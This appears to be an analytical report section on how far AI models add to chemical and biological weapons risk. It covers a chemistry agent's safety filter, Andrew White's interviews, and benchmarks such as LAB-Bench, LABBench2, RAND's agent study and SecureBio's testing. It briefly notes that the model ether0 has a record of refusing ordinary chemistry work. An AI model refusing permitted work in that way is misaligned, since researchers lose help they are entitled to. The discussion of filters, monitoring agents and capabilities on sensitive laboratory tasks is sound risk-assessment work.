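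Caldas Ramos and Cox describe two types of safety feature in Molecules. It can check whether a compound is a controlled substance or a chemical weapon, and it can look up the compound's hazard classification and LD50. A careful chemist needs this information to stay safe and within the law. However, screening alone doesn't stop anyone, and toxicity data is just as easy to use for harm.

The other feature is a filter meant to help Molecules recognise and refuse unsafe queries about "controlled substances or other prohibited applications". Caldas Ramos and Cox list it among the improvements made since May 2025. FutureHouse had said in June that it was already filtering its agents, so the new filter presumably replaced or extended an older one. The announcement does not specify which applications are prohibited.

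This filter has an advantage over the earlier safeguards because Edison runs Molecules on its own platform. Users cannot edit the code as they could in a private copy of ChemCrow, and the company can tighten the rules whenever it finds a gap. FutureHouse has no such control over copies of ether0 that people have already downloaded.

Caldas Ramos and Cox say the filter maintains "full performance on legitimate chemistry research", but they don't publish what share of unsafe queries it catches or what share of harmless ones it blocks. The second figure would be particularly useful because Molecules relies on ether0 for some of its designs, and ether0 has a record of refusing ordinary work.

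## How large White and Rodriques think the risk is

White has discussed the size of the risk at length in two podcast interviews. In the first, in late 2024, he talked mostly about what OpenAI's newest model could do. In the second, in January 2026, he reviewed what people had feared in 2023 and said which fears had come true. He did not put a number on the risk in either. Rodriques's remarks are much shorter.

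### White's tests of o1

White was still testing unreleased models for OpenAI in 2024, when the company was preparing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the work had become much more systematic since GPT-4. Standard benchmarks covered the routine questions by then, so he spent his time on wilder ideas, which he did not describe. He said o1 came close to completing them but tended to get stuck on one step.

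Small gains in a model's reliability at each step can make a large difference to what it can finish, because one wrong step can spoil a long plan. To illustrate with numbers that are not White's, a model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95% of the time will get the whole plan right in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the figure rises to about 82%.

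White had no chance to try a method he knew of for improving o1's results. It involves running the model 32 times on the same problem and taking the most common answer, which often corrects for occasional mistakes. His tests may therefore have understated what o1 could already do. He expected the next release to be able to plan chemical syntheses and laboratory procedures.

He thought biology was already very close to that point and chemistry was "still not there". He was surprised that biology was ahead, because biological sequences are often too long for a model to take in at once. But models seemed close on the work around the sequences, such as planning the steps for cloning, in which a biologist copies a piece of DNA, usually by inserting it into a living cell.

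This judgement was about plans on paper. In the same interview, White said that only laboratory measurement works every time in biology, and he doubted that a very intelligent model could find a cure for cancer just by thinking. The same limit would hinder someone trying to invent a new weapon more than someone copying a known one, who has less to discover.

### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

White also had a test result to support his view of biology, from a benchmark that FutureHouse built. LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) appeared in 2024, with both founders among its authors. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LABBench2* as the first benchmark for practical biological research tasks. It covers searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. The questions are multiple-choice to make grading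 easier.

ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, tests the ability to correct errors introduced into laboratory protocols. Legitimate researchers need this skill every week. It is also close to tacit knowledge, since much of what experienced biologists know is why procedures fail.

White said that o1 exceeded human level on ProtocolQA. The first public version of o1, o1-preview, scored 81% and human experts scored 79%, according to figures in the discussion of the LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36% and experts scored 38%.

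The people in that discussion disagreed about what this meant. One pointed out that two models can score about the same on ProtocolQA while one does twice as well as the other on BioLP-bench, so it isn't clear what either test measures. Another replied that experts and o1-preview had both scored about half as high on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, so BioLP-bench might simply be twice as hard. The reply is persuasive for o1-preview, which roughly matched the experts on both tests if the two groups of experts were comparable. The participants doubted that too. The result fits White's "very close" for biology better than it fits "above human level".

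Multiple-choice questions also help a model, because it can rule out the wrong answers. Laurent and colleagues note that OpenAI made its own version of ProtocolQA in which the model has to write an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still lists "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" among its tests for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI uses this version to judge how dangerous a model might be, although FutureHouse built the original to measure how useful a model is to biologists.

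LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, 125 of which test troubleshooting. For these, specialists change a detail in a real protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model receives the protocol and the bad result and must name a single cause. In some cases, it must find the error in a PDF of the protocol.

The results partly support what White said in 2024. Laurent and colleagues report that models have since passed human level on the original cloning questions, but repeat an earlier caution about how well those questions measured human performance. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark as a whole than on comparable parts of the old one. Models that could choose the right answer about an experiment evidently still could not design one reliably. The models tested came from late 2025, so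 the gap in scores has probably narrowed since.

### White's view in January 2026

In January 2026 White told Latent Space that one big question about CBRN weapons a few years earlier was how often people who want to cause harm fail because they don't know something. If missing knowledge was the main obstacle, a language model that supplied it could be very dangerous.

He thought the answer in 2023 was basically no, because much of the relevant chemistry was on Wikipedia and how most biological weapons affect the body was fairly well understood. He said that he and others had expected language models to enable a lot of misuse, but that this first wave had not happened.

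Concern then moved to laboratory protocols and whether a model could pass on tacit knowledge. White accepted that this carried some risk. He said several other groups had tested it well, developers had responded with refusals and filters, and people were still debating what to do about open models. Overall, he had not seen much evidence that AI had greatly accelerated misuse in practice.

That is reasonable evidence that no large wave of attacks has happened, but weak evidence about what the models can do. Attempts to make such weapons are rare and secret, so White might not hear about a failed one that AI had assisted. The filters he mentioned may also partly explain the lack of known attacks. If so, the danger would return with any equally capable model that lacks them, including an altered open-weights model.

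White was also calm about the risk because much of the difficulty is physical. He gave the example of nuclear weapons, where the work is mostly processing material in a great many centrifuges and the steps are not very secret. A language model might help someone organise this work more cleverly, but he did not think it would speed it up meaningfully. This also answers the question about nuclear weapons that he could not answer for officials in 2023.

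He warned that each kind of CBRN weapon is a little different. The nuclear example suits his argument unusually well because software cannot enrich uranium. Living organisms multiply by themselves, so in biology the quantity of material is less of an obstacle and skill matters more. LAB-Bench is meant to measure that skill, and White had found o1 most advanced in biology.

White also raised a difficulty for his own argument, which is that AI makes ordinary logistical tasks easier, such as finding a supplier, knowing what something should cost, deciding what to order first and dealing with a seller's paperwork. He thought people in AI safety paid too little attention to these effects. But he didn't find them especially sinister, and observed that email also makes it easier to order a centrifuge.

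The comparison with email probably understates the point. In the same episode, White said that supply problems, such as unavailable reagents and slow deliveries, often hold up AI-driven research. If logistics slow down a well-funded laboratory that much, they must slow down an amateur even more, so help with them could make a large difference. Suppliers' checks on their customers still matter either way.

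White then described a second wave of risk. He said some scenarios that had seemed too far-fetched to consider two years earlier now looked realistic. He named two areas: live troubleshooting, in which a model helps while someone carries out a procedure, and computational work, where missing knowledge may be more of an obstacle than it is in the laboratory. He said some smart people were working on the problem but had not solved it. He gave no examples and admitted that he was being vague.

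White said in the same interview that FutureHouse no longer thought it had to build automated laboratories, because a model can tell a scientist which experiment to do, and the scientist can film the work and show the video to the model. FutureHouse had defended ether0 with an argument from tacit knowledge, which would be much harder to make for a system that can watch a person work and comment on what went wrong.

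White was also uneasy about the official response. He said he did not want to be too political, but the US government seemed to be taking a slower and less intensive look at safety, while people elsewhere were thinking hard about it. He gave no details. Government testing had continued, however. In September 2025 OpenAI published an account of its work with official AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain.

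When one of the hosts asked whether people should spend more time on the problem, White said his opinion was not fully formed. He described waves of anxiety in which he thought too little work was being done, followed by times when he felt he should relax because there was plenty of time. Earlier in the interview, he had said that he tends to overestimate progress over months and underestimate it over years. By his own account, he is therefore more likely to expect a danger that is a few years away to arrive later than it does, rather than earlier.

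### Rodriques and other staff

The idea of two waves is White's, and nothing shows that Rodriques shares it. Rodriques's clearest remark is that somebody has to make the dangerous thing, which he told Duoto. He also put his name to the ether0 announcement, with its claim about tacit knowledge. Both fit White's point that much of the difficulty is physical, but Rodriques doesn't say in either how large the risk is or whether he thinks it has grown.

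Rodriques and White jointly supervised the technical work on LABBench2. The main text presents better scores as progress towards useful research tools and does not discuss misuse, even though OpenAI had been using part of the earlier benchmark to assess danger since 2024. Jon Laurent, who led both benchmarks, and his colleagues explain in detail how to measure the ability to troubleshoot an experiment, but not how worried anyone should be when a model acquires it. Rodriques or his staff may have said more in talks or interviews, but these statements alone don't justify describing White's estimate as FutureHouse's.

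### What tests in 2026 found

White's own company, Edison, is moving toward computational work, one of his two areas of concern. He told Latent Space that Edison had a version of Kosmos equipped with Boltz, an AI model of protein structure, though the version open to anyone who signs up did not include it. Specialised programs like this usually need an expert operator, which offers some protection against misuse. An agent that could run them for a beginner would remove some of that protection.

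In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested agents running on seven leading language models, some with open weights. They first asked the agents which biological tool suits a given job. Many of the models scored about 80% when the question simply described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to work out what a realistic research scenario required.

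In the second part, the agents had to use two tools, one that predicts how changes in a virus might help it escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. The tasks were deliberately simple, and included redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein. The agents could often do them, but most could not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or mistakes in working unsupervised, and had little to do with biology.

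Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they gave the agents, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and on one task it seemed to make many models do worse. An expert therefore would not reliably get much better results from the agent than a beginner. Leading closed models often refused, or a filter stopped them, particularly when a task involved viral proteins.

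This supports White's claim that computational misuse has become realistic enough to take seriously. It falls far short of showing that a beginner could design a weapon, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that more targeted testing is warranted. Their summary doesn't mention a comparison with chat assistants or with people using the tools unaided, so the study doesn't show how much of the ability comes from making the model an agent.

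The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop leading AI models. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* argues more generally that agents and biological tools together may create risks that are not apparent when developers test each alone, by letting less skilled people use advanced methods and letting experts do more harm than they could before. It also suggests, similarly to White's point about logistics, that agents could make a harmful project easier to carry out even if the science stays just as hard.

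The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes agents from chat assistants but measures neither. It concludes that developers need to monitor agents differently, because signs of danger may be spread over many tool calls, pieces of code and data requests, whereas with a chatbot a developer can look for them in a single request and its answer. This seems right, and it applies directly to Edison's platform, where an agent may work for hours on one request. However, the Forum cites the RAND study as evidence of what agents can already do, so the two sources should not count as independent support for White.

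The evidence on troubleshooting is stronger. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. That is about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6%. In 2024, o1-preview was about level with experts on ProtocolQA. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over experts suggests that these models no longer fall short at giving written troubleshooting advice.

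SecureBio, an independent evaluator, obtained the score from a version without OpenAI's biological filters and left out questions the model refused. The score therefore reflects the model's knowledge more than the help an ordinary user would get. Despite this score, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

These tests asked models to answer questions, much as a chat assistant would. SecureBio tested agents separately. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases exceeding the published results. Rebuilding a tool is harder than operating a finished one, and the result adds to the case that computational work deserves attention. But the agents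 and the question-answering models had different tasks, so their scores can't show which kind of system is more dangerous. The benchmarks also didn't measure whether a person would do better lab work with the model's help, which is the core of White's worry about live troubleshooting.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from FutureHouse and Edison's work on LABBench2, in which Laurent and colleagues ran the same models with and without tools, mainly web search and running code. Tools helped substantially with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trials. They also raised scores on DNA sequences and cloning, where the models understood what to do but made mistakes in copying long strings exactly. White had seen the same pattern with GPT-4 in 2022. Tools helped much less with specialised databases, and Laurent and colleagues don't single out any gain in troubleshooting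 protocols. All the tasks were ordinary research, so the comparison shows where tools make a model more capable in general, but not how much they would add to a harmful project.
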